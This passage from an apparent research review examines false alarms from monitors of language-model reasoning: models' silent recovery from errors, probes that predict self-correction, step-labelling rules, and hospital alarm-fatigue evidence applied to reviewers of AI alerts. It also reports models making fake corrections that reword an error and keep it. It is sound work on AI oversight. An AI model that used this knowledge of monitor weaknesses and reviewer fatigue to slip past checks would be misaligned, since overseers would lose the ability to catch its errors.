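Phan and colleagues attribute the silent recoveries to a hidden ability of the models to criticise their own reasoning. To check whether the models had memorised the benchmark, they tested them on newly written problems, and the R1 models recovered about as often (69–72%). When they hid the question and left only the corrupted working, the R1 models still recovered in 41–67% of cases. This second test is less convincing, because the model could have ignored the wrong conclusion and redone the sum from the numbers in the working. In the example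 they print, a woman uses 3 + 4 of her 16 eggs and sells the rest for $2 each, and the corrupted working repeats all of those numbers.

The same paper also measures what happens when nobody plants an error. A wrong conclusion followed by a right answer then made up at most 1.9% of cases, and less than 1% for every model except the smallest R1. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 55–78%, because every planted case contains an error and most natural cases don't. A fairer comparison divides the natural recoveries by the natural wrong conclusions:

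| Model, on GSM8K | Silent recovery from planted errors | Natural cases with a wrong conclusion | Share of these that ended in a right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 20% | 4.1% | 5% |
| R1, 8B | 55% | 17.5% | 11% |
| R1, 14B | 77% | 7.3% | 7% |
| R1, 32B | 74% | 5.5% | 9% |

The last column rests on only about 3 to 25 problems per model, but the gap is far too large to be noise.

The results for planted and natural errors lead to opposite expectations about false alarms. Suppose a monitor fires whenever the 32-billion-parameter model reaches a wrong conclusion in its working. If the model corrected these errors as often as it corrected the planted ones, at least 74% of the alarms would need no response, and an operator might reasonably suppress them. At the correction rate for natural errors, only 9% would need no response, so suppressing the alarms would mostly hide wrong answers.

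The gap between planted and natural errors is most likely due to selection. A planted error is usually one the model would not have made, in a problem it can solve. The 32-billion-parameter model got 94.5% of the GSM8K problems right when no errors were planted. Natural errors occur mostly in problems where the model's own computation goes wrong, and the model has to check its work with much the same computation.

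How often models recover from planted errors also depends on the model, the type of error and the prompt. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) found some recovery in every model tested, including those without special training in reasoning, but every model except R1 lost a meaningful amount of accuracy. In *Self-Correction Bench* (2025), adding the word "Wait" after the error raised the accuracy of Microsoft's Phi-4 from 33% to 70%, about the level of the version trained for reasoning.

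The natural figures also miss some corrections. Phan and colleagues compared the conclusion of the working with the final answer, so their 5–11% covers only errors that the model fixed in the final answer. If the model repaired an error partway through its working, the reasoning counts as correct.

### Reflection mostly confirms the first answer

Reasoning models often keep checking an answer after they reach it. *First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) examined what this checking achieves, using 3,427 solutions from each of eight reasoning models on five maths benchmarks. A language model marked every line that arrived at a candidate answer, and human checkers accepted 94% of the marks in a sample. The researchers called the text between one candidate answer and the next a reflection, and recorded whether the answer changed.

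More than 90% of reflections left the answer unchanged, and usually less than 2% changed a wrong answer to a right one. As with Phan and colleagues' 1.9%, the denominator matters. The 2% is a share of all reflections, including the many that follow an answer that is already right, so it is not the share of wrong answers that models fix.

The change in accuracy gives a better estimate of how often models correct errors. Final answers were 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points more accurate than first candidate answers, although reflections took up 17–48% of all tokens. If 75% of a model's first candidates are right, a gain of 3 points means it corrected a net 12% of the wrong ones. That is close to the natural rate for the R1 models. This estimate also leaves out errors the model fixed before its first candidate answer.

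In *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026) used GPT-4o to look for changes of strategy in more than a million solutions by small Qwen and Llama models to maths problems, cryptic crosswords and sliding-block puzzles. About 6.3% of the solutions contained a change of strategy, and these were typically less accurate than the rest. This doesn't prove that the changes did harm, since models may change course mainly on problems they are already failing. Even so, the correlation is evidence against cancelling a monitor's alarm when the model writes something like "Wait, let me reconsider".

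Some visible corrections also fail to fix the error. In *FoE*, Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2026) told Qwen3-8B that its working contained an error and classified its responses. When told during its first solution, the model made a real correction 67% of the time, but 32% of the time it changed the wording and kept reasoning from the wrong result. When told during later solutions, it made these fake corrections 64% of the time and refused to correct anything 31% of the time.

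### Errors that propagate and errors that cease

If models sometimes recover, a monitor needs a way to represent recovery. Most training data for step-by-step scoring has none. The usual practice is to label steps up to the first error and to treat everything after it as wrong. Yang, He and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the First Error*, replaced this with two rules for the steps that follow an error:

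- **Error propagation:** a step that builds on the earlier error, without correcting it or starting a new approach, is wrong.
- **Error cessation:** a step that corrects the earlier error, or starts a new approach that is free of errors, is right.

Here is how the labels differ on an invented solution to the egg problem, in which the model notices its slip:

| Step | First error treated as final | Propagation and cessation | Label from the final answer |
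|---|---|---|---|
| 3 + 4 = 6 eggs used | wrong | wrong | right |
| 16 − 6 = 10 eggs left | wrong | wrong | right |
| Wait, 3 + 4 = 7 | wrong | right | right |
| 16 − 7 = 9 eggs left | wrong | right | right |
| 9 × $2 = $18 | wrong | right | right |

A monitor trained on the first set of labels can correctly raise an alarm at the first step, but the alarm never clears. If alarms are counted per step, one error produces three false alarms after the model has fixed it. After the first error, the monitor also can't distinguish a new error from a sound step, because both carry the same label. A monitor trained on labels from the final answer learns to ignore the error. Only the middle column shows whether the solution currently depends on an uncorrected error, which is what an operator would want to know during the run.

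Yang and colleagues tested three existing scorers on two sets of solutions that all had correct final answers. One set had no errors in the working. The other contained errors that the model had corrected. The scorers should have accepted both:

| Scorer | Accepted, error-free working | Accepted, self-corrected working |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 98% | 88% |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 93% | 59% |
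| MathShepherd-PRM-7B | 79% | 27% |

These scorers read text instead of activations, but a probe trained on the same labels would probably have the same problem.

The researchers then trained a scorer on 1.7 million examples labelled with the new rules. In a test on single steps, it rejected 19% of the correct ones, while the Skywork scorer rejected 65% and the MathShepherd scorer 62%. The Qwen scorer rejected only 3%, but 37% of the steps it passed were wrong, compared with 15% for the new scorer. The new labels thus gave a better balance between the two kinds of mistake, though rejecting about one in five correct steps would still produce many false alarms if each rejection caused an interruption.

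Even with the right rules, it can be hard to decide when an error has been resolved. Jiang and colleagues traced which errors in a solution led to others. When they corrected only a later error by hand, the original kept causing new errors, which appeared much more slowly once the original was corrected. An alarm should therefore clear only when the model has fixed the original error, not just a later error it caused.

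Whether an error can be corrected also depends on the model. Yang and colleagues labelled the steps of 1,000 solutions by whether a model restarted from each step reached the right answer. The labels from a Qwen and a Llama model matched on only 79% of the steps, and they matched less often on longer solutions. An operator who changes the model can't assume that the new one will correct the same errors.

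### Could internal signals tell a monitor to hold its alarm?

A monitor would not have to wait for a correction to appear in the text if the activations showed that one was coming. The signal would have to distinguish errors the model will fix from those it won't before the alarm is due. Several experiments have found internal signals that accompany correction, but none has yet done this for errors that arise naturally in reasoning.

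In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) pushed models off topic by adding a vector for an irrelevant concept to their activations at every token. In one run, Llama-3.3-70B began answering a probability question by describing body positions, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and returned to probability. It restarted like this in 7.4% of responses, and the restart improved the answer in about half of those.

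The researchers also identified 26 features that behaved differently when a response did not match its question. Features are directions in the model's activations that often correspond to a recognisable concept. Across 146 episodes of self-correction, these 26 were 4.4 times as active during the off-topic text as in baseline episodes without self-correction, and their activity fell after the model restarted. Activity in a separate group of features related to backtracking rose as the correction approached. Switching off the 26 features cut the number of restarts by 25%, so they help cause the correction.

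Even so, activity in these features isn't necessarily a good reason to hold back an alarm. In more than 92% of the steered responses, the model never restarted, and many of those responses had presumably drifted off topic too. If the features respond to off-topic text in general, a monitor that held back its alarm whenever they were active would usually be wrong. A useful test would compare the features' activity during drift that the model later corrected and drift that it didn't. The visible text may also matter more than any internal alarm to whether the model restarts. When McKenzie and colleagues gave the off-topic text to the same model without steering, it restarted in 7–13.5% of cases, more often than under steering.

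*How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the right comparison. The researchers asked Gemma 3 27B trivia questions, showed it its own answers, asked whether they were correct and then let it answer again. Accuracy rose from 75.5% to 79.2%. The researchers also trained probes on the activations at the line break just after the first answer, before the model was asked to check it. Among 856 wrong answers that the model changed, a probe predicted which changes would produce a correct answer with an AUROC of 0.61. The model's stated confidence and token probabilities predicted this no better than chance.

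An AUROC of 0.61 means the scores only weakly separate errors the model will fix from those it will not. If the scores for the two groups follow bell curves of equal width, their averages are about 0.4 standard deviations apart (a d′ of 0.4). Suppose the model gives 90 wrong answers and will fix 30 of them, which is roughly the success rate in the experiment. A threshold that suppresses the alarm for 15 of those 30 would also suppress it for about 20 errors the model will not fix, so more than half of the suppressed alarms would have been warranted.

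The probes did better, at 0.81 to 0.86, when the researchers supplied the wrong answers, so results from supplied errors may again be a poor guide to errors the model makes itself. A probe also reached 0.86 on the model's own errors in a task with three possible labels. However, the directions that predicted successful correction in the two tasks were almost unrelated, so a probe trained on one task would probably be useless on the other. In all of these tests, a prompt asked the model to reconsider, and without such a prompt the model may never use what the probe detects.

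In written reasoning on GSM8K, Phan and colleagues' probe for recovery from planted errors had an AUROC between 0.89 and 0.99. Like their probe for the planted errors themselves, this recovery probe gives its result late, so it could withdraw an alarm at the end but not prevent one while the model is working. The error probe would be a poor substitute for the recovery probe because it classified 64–68% of the unrecovered runs as recoveries.

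A strong internal sign of error is not evidence that the model will act on it. Yuan and colleagues found that in 65% of wrong solutions, the model stated high confidence while their probe gave a high error score. When they tried to repair wrong solutions by copying in activations from correct ones, the output became incoherent, so accuracy fell to zero. The probe's score may accurately indicate an error without being a signal the model uses to correct it.

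Even the best probe may only be able to estimate the chance that a model will correct an error it has just made. Models usually pick their tokens partly at random, so the same run could continue with a correction or without one. Subhnil and colleagues similarly point out that the step at which a solution becomes unrecoverable depends partly on what the model writes later.

Their results show that even this estimate depends heavily on how researchers train the probe. They compared solutions that a single step had made unrecoverable with "near misses", wrong solutions from which the model could still have succeeded at every point they tested. A probe trained on final answers rated the unrecoverable solution as more likely to be correct in 76% of comparisons. A probe that read the same layers but was trained partly on success rates after restarts did so in 40%. A rule that held back the alarm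 when the first probe's score was high would therefore have been more likely to hold it back for unrecoverable solutions than for near misses.

A fixed waiting period is the obvious baseline for any such signal. The signal is worth using only if it removes more nonactionable alarms than waiting does, for the same number of missed errors.

### Natural rates by model and task

The most direct measurement of natural recovery comes from Theron (2026), in *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens*. Four models without special reasoning training made 15,200 attempts at maths problems. Theron kept the problems that each model solved in between 15% and 85% of its attempts, and Claude Opus 5.5 located the first wrong step in each attempt. From the published counts, one can work out how a perfect detector of first errors would perform if its target were a wrong final answer:

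| Model | Attempts with an error | Of these, right in the end | Transient share | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 489 | 34 | 7% | 5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 701 | 120 | 17% | 16% |
| Mistral-7B | 761 | 72 | 9% | 14% |
| Phi-4 | 66 | 5 | 8% | 5% |

So even if such a monitor never misread an internal state, between 5% and 16% of the correct attempts would set it off.

Some of these recoveries may not be real. In a validation test, Claude reported an error in 3 of 100 solutions that had none. At that rate, about 20 of Qwen's 34 recoveries could be Claude's mistakes, but only about 20 of Llama's 120. Theron checked 30 of Claude's labels by hand, but all were from attempts with wrong answers, so the check didn't cover any recoveries. An attempt can also reach the right answer without any correction if the wrong step didn't matter. At the first wrong step, the models' average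 stated confidence that they were on track was still between 95% and 99.9%, so their own statements don't help identify the errors.

Jiang and colleagues tested reasoning models on harder problems and compared the first full solution in the models' reasoning with later ones. Their figures imply that later solutions corrected 5–8% of wrong first solutions on problems from AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, and 1–4% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. All five models changed right solutions to wrong ones more often than the reverse. This seems to conflict with the small net gain that Kang and colleagues found. The difference may be partly because Kang and colleagues looked at the model's final answer, which need not come from the later solutions.

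How often models correct their errors probably depends more on the task than these maths results suggest. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) asked five models to revise their answers. On puzzles where the model has to find true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula, the models fixed between 50% and 100% of their wrong answers. On multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, they fixed 10–19%, and some of those fixes may have been lucky guesses. Checking a proposed solution to the logic puzzle is easy, while checking an expert-level answer takes much the same knowledge as finding it. These rates are for prompted revision, but they suggest that transient errors will be most common where a model can easily check its own work.

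Studies of "recoverable" errors sometimes measure whether a model could have avoided an error, rather than whether it would correct one. *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) reports that a substantial subset of failed solutions are locally recoverable, meaning that another attempt from the last valid step before the error reaches the right answer. Because these attempts start before the error, they don't show whether the model would have corrected it.

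The biggest gap in the evidence concerns errors that a reasoning model makes and corrects within its working, which may be very common. Jiang and colleagues counted an average of 1.1 independent errors, each with possible knock-on errors, in Qwen3-8B's first solutions to GSM8K problems. In Phan and colleagues' tests, the smaller Qwen3-4B answered 96% of GSM8K problems correctly. If the count covers all solutions and the error labels are accurate, most of those errors must have been corrected or harmless. A monitor that fired on every wrong step could then have a transient share far above the 7–17% in Theron's table. However, Phan and colleagues report that the working behind a correct answer is typically correct throughout. Nobody has labelled every step of a large sample of natural solutions to settle the disagreement.

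There is almost no evidence from outside mathematics. McKenzie and colleagues found no explicit restart in 7,892 ordinary explanations written without steering, which suggests that visible corrections are rare in everyday prose from models that don't reason at length. None of these studies measured how often a model starts on a deceptive or harmful course and then abandons it, or how often an agent corrects a mistaken plan before acting. Most of the models studied are small open models, and their rates may not hold for the strongest current systems.

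## What repeated false alarms do to the people who answer them

If a monitor fires mostly on errors that the model corrects, the people who receive its alarms may learn to ignore them, including the few that matter. Hospitals use the term "alarm fatigue" for responding more slowly, more weakly or not at all after many alarms that needed no response. Most of the evidence comes from bedside monitors. Most of their alarms almost certainly need no response. The evidence that these alarms slow nurses' responses is mixed, and the evidence that they harm patients is weak.

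### A month of alarms in five intensive care units

*Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (Drew, Harris and colleagues, 2014) covers every alarm from the 77 adult intensive care beds at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) during the 31 days of March 2013. The 461 patients set off 2,558,760 alarms, or about 53 per patient per hour. Of these, 1,154,201 concerned heart rhythm, 612,927 a vital sign outside its limits, and 791,632 a technical problem such as a loose electrode. Most appeared only as text on a screen, but 381,560 made a sound, which works out to 187 audible alarms per occupied bed per day, or about one every eight minutes.

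Four nurse researchers then checked all 12,671 alarms for six serious heart rhythms. They compared seven electrical views of the heart with the patient's blood pressure and oxygen signals. For example, they counted an alarm for a stopped heart as false if any of the seven views showed a heartbeat. When pairs of researchers checked the same 300 alarms, they agreed on 95% of them. Of all the alarms, 88.8% were false, meaning the patient didn't have the rhythm. The rate ranged from 32% for ventricular fibrillation to 97% for an abnormally slow ventricular rhythm. Even brushing one's teeth can make six of the seven views look like a deadly arrhythmia.

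One patient, whose heartbeat barely registered in most of the views, produced 45% of the checked alarms and so heavily influenced the 88.8% figure. But even if all of that patient's alarms were false, about 80% of the others were false too.

Another patient had a persistent irregular heart rhythm and a heart rate of 130–135, just above the alarm limit of 130. Nobody changed the settings, and the monitor raised an average of 211 alarms an hour for six days. Most of these alarms were probably accurate but gave the staff no new information. An alarm can therefore be nonactionable even when the condition that triggers it persists.

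### Arrhythmias that stop by themselves

In the UCSF data, the closest parallel to a transient error is ventricular tachycardia, a run of fast beats that starts in the heart's lower chambers. The monitor raised an alarm after six such beats at a rate of at least 100 a minute, which takes less than four seconds. The treatment guidelines that Drew and colleagues cite call for drugs only if the rhythm lasts at least 30 seconds or causes symptoms.

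After the researchers set aside one patient whose implanted device had quickly ended 334 episodes, 168 true alarms remained. In 85% of these the rhythm stopped within 10 seconds, and in 93% within 30, too soon to warrant treatment. Although the alarms were accurate, the heart usually corrected itself, much as a model can drop a wrong intermediate answer.

The other 12 episodes were all life-threatening, and five of the six patients who had them died. An operator therefore can't dismiss this alarm just because 93% of true alarms aren't life-threatening. When the alarm sounds, the operator can't use the episode's length to tell the two groups apart, because every episode has lasted only a few seconds. Drew and colleagues suggest that a very fast rate or a drop in blood pressure might distinguish them, but they didn't test this. Waiting for the rhythm to persist would remove many alarms, though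 they consider a 30-second wait too extreme.

Self-correcting arrhythmias were a small part of the problem. The same alarm fired 3,352 times when there was no ventricular tachycardia, more than 20 times as often as it fired on an episode that stopped within 30 seconds. In that hospital, better detection would have helped far more than perfectly predicting which arrhythmias would stop. For an AI monitor as accurate as Phan and colleagues' probe for planted errors, predicting which errors the model will correct may help more than better detection.

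The balance also varies within hospitals. Bonafide, Lin and colleagues (2015), in *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time*, judged from video and monitor data whether each alarm at a children's hospital was right about the patient, and whether it called for treatment or a consultation:

| Unit | Alarms | Mistaken | Right, but no response needed | Response needed |
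|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive care | 1,014 | 24% | 63% | 13% |
| General ward | 1,431 | 61% | 38% | 1% |

Most of the unnecessary alarms in intensive care would have occurred even with perfect sensors. Brief events set off some of these alarms, and sustained readings that the staff considered acceptable probably set off others.

Brief alarms are common, but they don't prove that the patient recovered unaided. *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds*, a study of a Kenyan newborn unit, counted 565,413 alarms from oxygen monitors, and 87% lasted 30 seconds or less. In *Reducing Alarm Burden in a Level IV Neonatal Intensive Care Unit*, 67% of the lower-priority oxygen alarms ended without anyone silencing them, but the monitor's log couldn't show whether a nurse had turned up the oxygen in the meantime. Logs from an AI monitor would be just as ambiguous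 if the alarm can change what the model does next.

### Response times after many nonactionable alarms

Bonafide and colleagues wanted to know whether these alarms made nurses slower. They mounted up to six cameras in each patient's room and filmed 36 nurses for 210 hours. When an alarm sounded with no clinician in the room, they timed how long the nurse took to come in or look through the door or window. They then compared this with the number of nonactionable alarms that the same patient had set off in the previous two hours:

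| Unit | Nonactionable alarms in the previous two hours | Alarms timed | Half answered within | 90% answered within |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive care | 0–29 | 70 | 1.6 min | 18.6 min |
| Intensive care | 30–79 | 122 | 6.3 min | 22.5 min |
| Intensive care | 80 or more | 27 | 16.0 min | 32.0 min |
| General ward | 0–29 | 159 | 9.8 min | 25.0 min |
| General ward | 30–79 | 211 | 11.6 min | 44.6 min |
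| General ward | 80 or more | 58 | 8.3 min | 63.8 min |

In a statistical model fitted to all the response times, the typical response in intensive care took 2.8, 5.3 and 8.5 minutes at the lowest, middle and highest levels of exposure. On the ward it took 7.7, 11.5 and 15.6 minutes. The modelled response time therefore tripled in intensive care and doubled on the ward, although the difference between the middle and highest levels was not significant in either unit. On the ward, only the slower responses got slower, and the median response time was shortest at the highest exposure.

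Alarm fatigue would produce this pattern, but so would sensible learning, because the study counted alarms from the same patient. A nurse who has checked on a child five times and found nothing wrong has good reason not to hurry the sixth time. Children with many alarms may also have differed in how ill they were, and their nurses may have been busier. The study had too few nurses and patients for the researchers to adjust for any of this. They also chose the three exposure levels after seeing how unevenly the alarms were spread. Few of the alarms signaled emergencies. Only five of the 2,445 alarms for clinical conditions were for critical arrhythmias, and all five were false.

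Bonafide and colleagues cite one earlier study with a similar result. In that study, Voepel-Lewis and colleagues (2013) found slower responses to low-oxygen alarms for the quarter of adult surgical patients who had the most alarms.

The effect disappeared in a larger study that Bonafide's team published in 2017. The team filmed 38 nurses and 100 children for 551 hours and this time adjusted for other factors. The number of recent nonactionable alarms no longer predicted response time, and Healio's *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition* (2017) lists the factors that did, among them the severity of the condition and the number of patients per nurse. Becker's Hospital Review's *Study: These factors impact nurse response time to bedside monitor alarms* gives the adjusted medians:

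| Circumstance | Response time if so | Response time if not |
|---|---|---|
| The alarm was for a lethal arrhythmia | 1.2 min | 10.4 min |
| The nurse had only one patient | 3.5 min | 10.6 min |
| The nurse had under a year of experience | 4.4 min | 8.8 min |
| An earlier alarm for the child had required intervention | 5.5 min | 10.7 min |
| No family member was at the bedside | 6.3 min | 11.7 min |

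Most of these differences look like good judgement. Nurses responded faster when the alarm was for something deadly, when the child had already needed help, and when no relative was there to call them. Good judgement less easily explains why experienced nurses responded more slowly. In *Nurse response times vary with pediatric monitor alarms*, Livernois quotes the researchers, who suggest that long-term exposure to nonactionable alarms may matter more than exposure over a few hours. That would fit the slower responses, but so would greater confidence in deciding which alarms can wait. Response times also grew by 15% with each hour of the shift, which would triple them over eight hours if the increase compounds, though ordinary tiredness could cause this without any alarms.

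Only 50 of the 11,745 alarms in the 2017 study were actionable. Nurses answered those in under a minute on average, which Children's Hospital of Philadelphia's *How Can We Improve Nurse Response Times to Bedside Alarms?* takes as a sign that they were very good at predicting which alarms mattered. That inference may be partly circular. In the 2015 study, an alarm usually counted as actionable because a clinician acted on it. If the 2017 study used the same definition, a quick response made an alarm more likely to count as actionable, because the nurse was more likely to arrive before the problem had passed.

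Joshi, van de Mortel and colleagues (2017), in *The heuristics of nurse responsiveness to critical patient monitor and ventilator alarms*, found more signs of selective attention in a Dutch newborn unit with private rooms. Cameras recorded 5,451 critical alarms from ten infants. When the nurse was out of the room, only 26% of alarms got a response within 90 seconds. The short length of many alarms helps explain the low rate. The median low-oxygen alarm lasted 10 seconds, while a nurse who responded typically took 55 seconds to arrive. Each extra 20 seconds of alarm raised the odds of a response by 15%.

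In the same data, alarm counts alone explained the nurses' behaviour poorly. Two infants set off alarms at nearly the same rate, 5.6 and 5.4 an hour, but the odds of a response were about 20 times higher for one than for the other, after adjusting for the type and length of the alarms. The infant with the lower odds had a chronic lung disease, and Joshi and colleagues report that nurses generally responded more slowly to chronically ill infants and faster to unstable ones.

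Emergency department staff respond more slowly when alarms are more frequent, especially to milder alarms. Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues (2025), in *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department*, analysed 396,011 alarms from three Swedish hospitals. Staff confirmed severe alarms after a median of 11 seconds and milder ones after 132. The median rose by one second for every 128 additional alarms per hour for severe alarms, and for every 4.8 for mild ones. Technical alarms alone varied from about 100 an hour before dawn to 350 in the afternoon. An increase of that size would add about 2 seconds to the response to severe alarms and 50 seconds to mild ones. Busy hours also bring more patients, so the additional alarms may not be the cause of the slower responses. The researchers also couldn't tell true alarms from false ones.

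### Workload and the share of alarms answered

A simulator avoids some of these confounds because the researchers decide which alarms sound. Shanmugham, Strawderman and colleagues (2018), in *Alarm-Related Workload in Default and Modified Alarm Settings*, had 30 nurses and nursing assistants look after three mannequins while doing other chores, such as phoning the pharmacy. Half worked with a monitor on its default settings, which produced 18 alarms. The other half worked with settings adapted to the patient, which produced 11.

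Participants with the default settings addressed 68.9% of their alarms, while those with the adapted settings addressed 86.7%. The adapted group also made errors on fewer of the alarms they addressed (2.6%, compared with 9.5%) and had a lower average workload rating (52.4, compared with 57.6). Across all 30 participants, those with higher workload ratings tended to address a smaller share of their alarms (a correlation of −0.54).

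These response rates don't establish that fewer alarms make people more responsive, because all seven alarms that the researchers removed were nonactionable. Both groups had the same eight actionable alarms, but the default group also had ten nonactionable ones and the other group had three. The default group addressed about 12.4 alarms per person, and the other group about 9.5. If everyone answered all eight actionable alarms, the default group answered 44% of its nonactionable alarms and the other group about 51%. Almost the whole difference in response rates could therefore arise because people skip about half of the nonactionable alarms, whichever settings they have. Comparing responses to the eight shared alarms would settle the matter, but Shanmugham and colleagues report only the overall rates. The correlation has a similar weakness because it pools the two groups, and the default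 group had both more alarms to deal with and more that were safe to skip.

### Cry-wolf experiments

Psychologists have tested the idea more directly by controlling how often a warning is false. In *Cry Wolf* (1984), Breznitz described experiments in which volunteers were threatened with an electric shock, told it was cancelled, and then threatened again. They showed weaker physical signs of fear the second time. This is the cry-wolf effect in its simplest form, but fearing a shock is quite different from deciding whether to investigate an alarm.

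*System operator response to warnings of danger* (Getty, Swets and colleagues, 1995) found that people reacted more slowly when a smaller share of warnings was true. In *Human probability matching behaviour in response to alarms of varying reliability* (Bliss, Gilson and Deaton, 1995), alarms interrupted participants during a demanding task. About 90% of participants matched their response rate to the reliability of the alarms, so they answered roughly a quarter of the alarms if a quarter were true. The other 10% or so answered nearly all or nearly none.

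Matching feels like a reasonable compromise, but it is a poor strategy for someone who can't tell true alarms from false ones. Suppose that 25% of alarms are true, that answering one costs 1 unit, and that ignoring a true one costs 10. The average costs per alarm are then:

answer all = 1

answer none = 0.25 × 10 = 2.5

match = 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 2.5 = 2.125

Someone who matches loses more than twice as much as someone who answers every alarm. If answering an alarm meant losing 3 units instead of 1, it would be best to answer none. Either answering all or answering none always beats a mixture, unless the two lead to equal losses.

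Matching would also make transient errors more harmful than their effect on precision suggests. In the example from the first section, the hypothetical monitor caught 90% of wrong answers, and transient errors lowered its precision from 65% to 25%. A reviewer who answers alarms at random, at a rate equal to the precision, would act on

0.90 × 0.65 = 58% of wrong answers without the transient errors

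0.90 × 0.25 = 23% of wrong answers with them

The monitor's own detection rate is the same in both cases. The loss comes entirely from the reviewer.

False alarms may also affect what people do when no alarm sounds. *On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2007) distinguished compliance, acting when an alarm sounds, from reliance, trusting the system when it is silent. Thirty-two students did a tracking task while an imperfect system helped them watch for faults. Misses mainly reduced reliance, but false alarms reduced both compliance and reliance, and they hurt overall performance more than misses did. An operator who accepts many false alarms to avoid a few misses may therefore lose some of the benefit, because people stop trusting the monitor altogether.

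Professionals don't always respond to false alarms as students do in laboratory studies. *False Alerts in Air Traffic Control Conflict Alerting System* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) examined 495 warnings from live air traffic control that two aircraft were getting too close. About 45% were false, and the share ranged from 28% to 58% between control centres. Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but the study found no evidence that the unanswered alerts were true or that these controllers responded more slowly. Controllers had often changed an aircraft's course before the alert appeared.

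The controllers could see the aircraft on their screens and didn't depend on the alert to find a conflict. The children's nurses knew a lot about their patients, and in the 2017 study they too showed no effect of recent false alarms. In the experiments on alarm reliability, participants had much less information besides the alarm's track record. The cry-wolf effect may therefore be strongest where people have no other way to judge an alarm. Precision probably matters too, since more than half of the air traffic alerts were true, compared with 1 in 235 alarms in the 2017 hospital study.

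### How strong is the link to patient harm?

Safety bodies treat alarm fatigue as a proven danger. In 2010, newspapers reported the death of a patient whose monitor had raised several low-heart-rate alarms that none of the staff on duty recalled hearing. Government investigators concluded that alarm fatigue contributed to the death. Shanmugham and colleagues also cite a count of 566 alarm-related deaths reported to the US Food and Drug Administration.

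Incident reports show that people can die after staff miss an alarm, but not how much the risk rises with the number of alarms, because they start from the deaths and leave out the ignored alarms that did no harm. Measuring that increase would require comparing units that have many alarms with similar units that have few, or running a trial that reduces the alarms in some units and counts the injuries.

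Recent reviews haven't filled this gap. *Alarm fatigue in healthcare* (Michels, Gilbert and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 32 publications. Questionnaires were by far the most common way to measure alarm fatigue, and only two of the studies were laboratory experiments. The review links false alarms to delayed care, serious harm and death, but its sources for this are an earlier review and a cross-sectional survey, which can't show causation because it measures everything at one time. The reviewers did not assess the quality of the studies.

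Bråberg, Vesterlund and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses*, reviewed 13 more narrowly chosen articles, again regardless of quality. Their evidence on patient safety consists of incident reports and nurses' own accounts. In one case, a patient died after staff had switched off the alarms around an operation and not switched them back on. Alarm fatigue may have been the reason, but staff can also forget to reactivate an alarm for other reasons. The review has better evidence that alarms wear nurses down. In one study it cites, 75% of the nurses said that frequent, loud alarms added to their physical exhaustion.

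So the link from alarm counts to patient harm is plausible but unproven, and nobody can quantify it. The weak evidence does not mean the risk is small. Only 50 alarms in 551 hours of video needed a response, so even a large study would record very few cases in which a nurse missed one and the child came to harm.

### From the bedside to a queue of AI alarms

The finding that carries over best is that people adjust their response to an alarm according to how often it turns out to matter. It is not specific to hospitals, and Bliss and colleagues found it in people with no medical training. The problem of shared responsibility probably carries over too. Johansson and colleagues interviewed 20 emergency staff, and nearly all felt that the whole team was responsible for alarms. One physician described alarms that kept sounding because everyone assumed they were someone else's problem. Alerts in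 a review queue could go unanswered for the same reason if no specific person is responsible for the queue.

Noise matters much less for AI alarms. Part of the burden on nurses is physical, since they work for hours amid beeping, often from other nurses' patients. An AI alarm is more likely to be a line in a queue. Silent alarms still take attention, though. Drew and colleagues counted silent messages because nurses notice them and have to decide whether to respond.

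Shift work also seems a weak reason to expect different results, at least for self-reported fatigue. For *Determining Factors of Alarm Fatigue among Nurses in Intensive Care Units*, Lewandowska, Mędrzycka-Dąbrowska and colleagues (2023) surveyed 400 Polish nurses and found slightly more alarm fatigue among those on 12-hour shifts. But shift length, training and type of unit together explained no more than 6% of the variation. In *Assessment of alarm fatigue among intensive care unit nurses*, a survey of 70 German nurses, those who worked more than eight days a month reported about as much alarm fatigue as those who worked fewer. The 15% slowdown per hour in the 2017 video study is a better reason to keep review sessions short, whatever its cause.

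Reviewers' lack of context is more worrying. Nurses can use the diagnosis, the patient's last few hours and the type of alarm to decide which alarms are urgent. Someone who reviews flagged AI conversations may see each one for the first time, with little more than a score. These conditions are closer to those in the laboratory experiments than to those in the children's hospital, so reviewers may show a stronger cry-wolf effect than nurses do. If so, reporting what the monitor detected and how the run continued might help more than making the monitor slightly more accurate.

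Reviewers of AI alarms also can't check the model as directly as a nurse can check a patient. A nurse can often see within seconds of entering the room whether a child is all right. Even so, *Improving the Safety, Effectiveness, and Efficiency of Clinical Alarm Systems* (Sowan, Staggers and colleagues, 2021) reports a simulation in which only 15 of 30 intensive care nurses could troubleshoot a false heart-rhythm alarm on the monitor. When an AI model corrects a wrong intermediate answer between two layers, the correction doesn't appear in the text, so the reviewer will probably conclude that the activation monitor was mistaken and trust it less the next time.

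## What a false alarm costs when it interrupts a model or fills a review queue

A false alarm costs little until someone or something responds to it. The response can be anything from a line in a log to the end of a long task:

| Response to the alarm | Cost if the alarm was false |
|---|---|
| Record it in a log | Almost nothing, apart from the time of anyone who reads the log |
| Ask the model to rethink | Extra computation, and sometimes a right answer |
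| Block one action | A retry, and sometimes a useful action |
| Stop the run | All the work the run would have completed |
| Send it to a reviewer | The reviewer's time, and some of their attention to later alarms |

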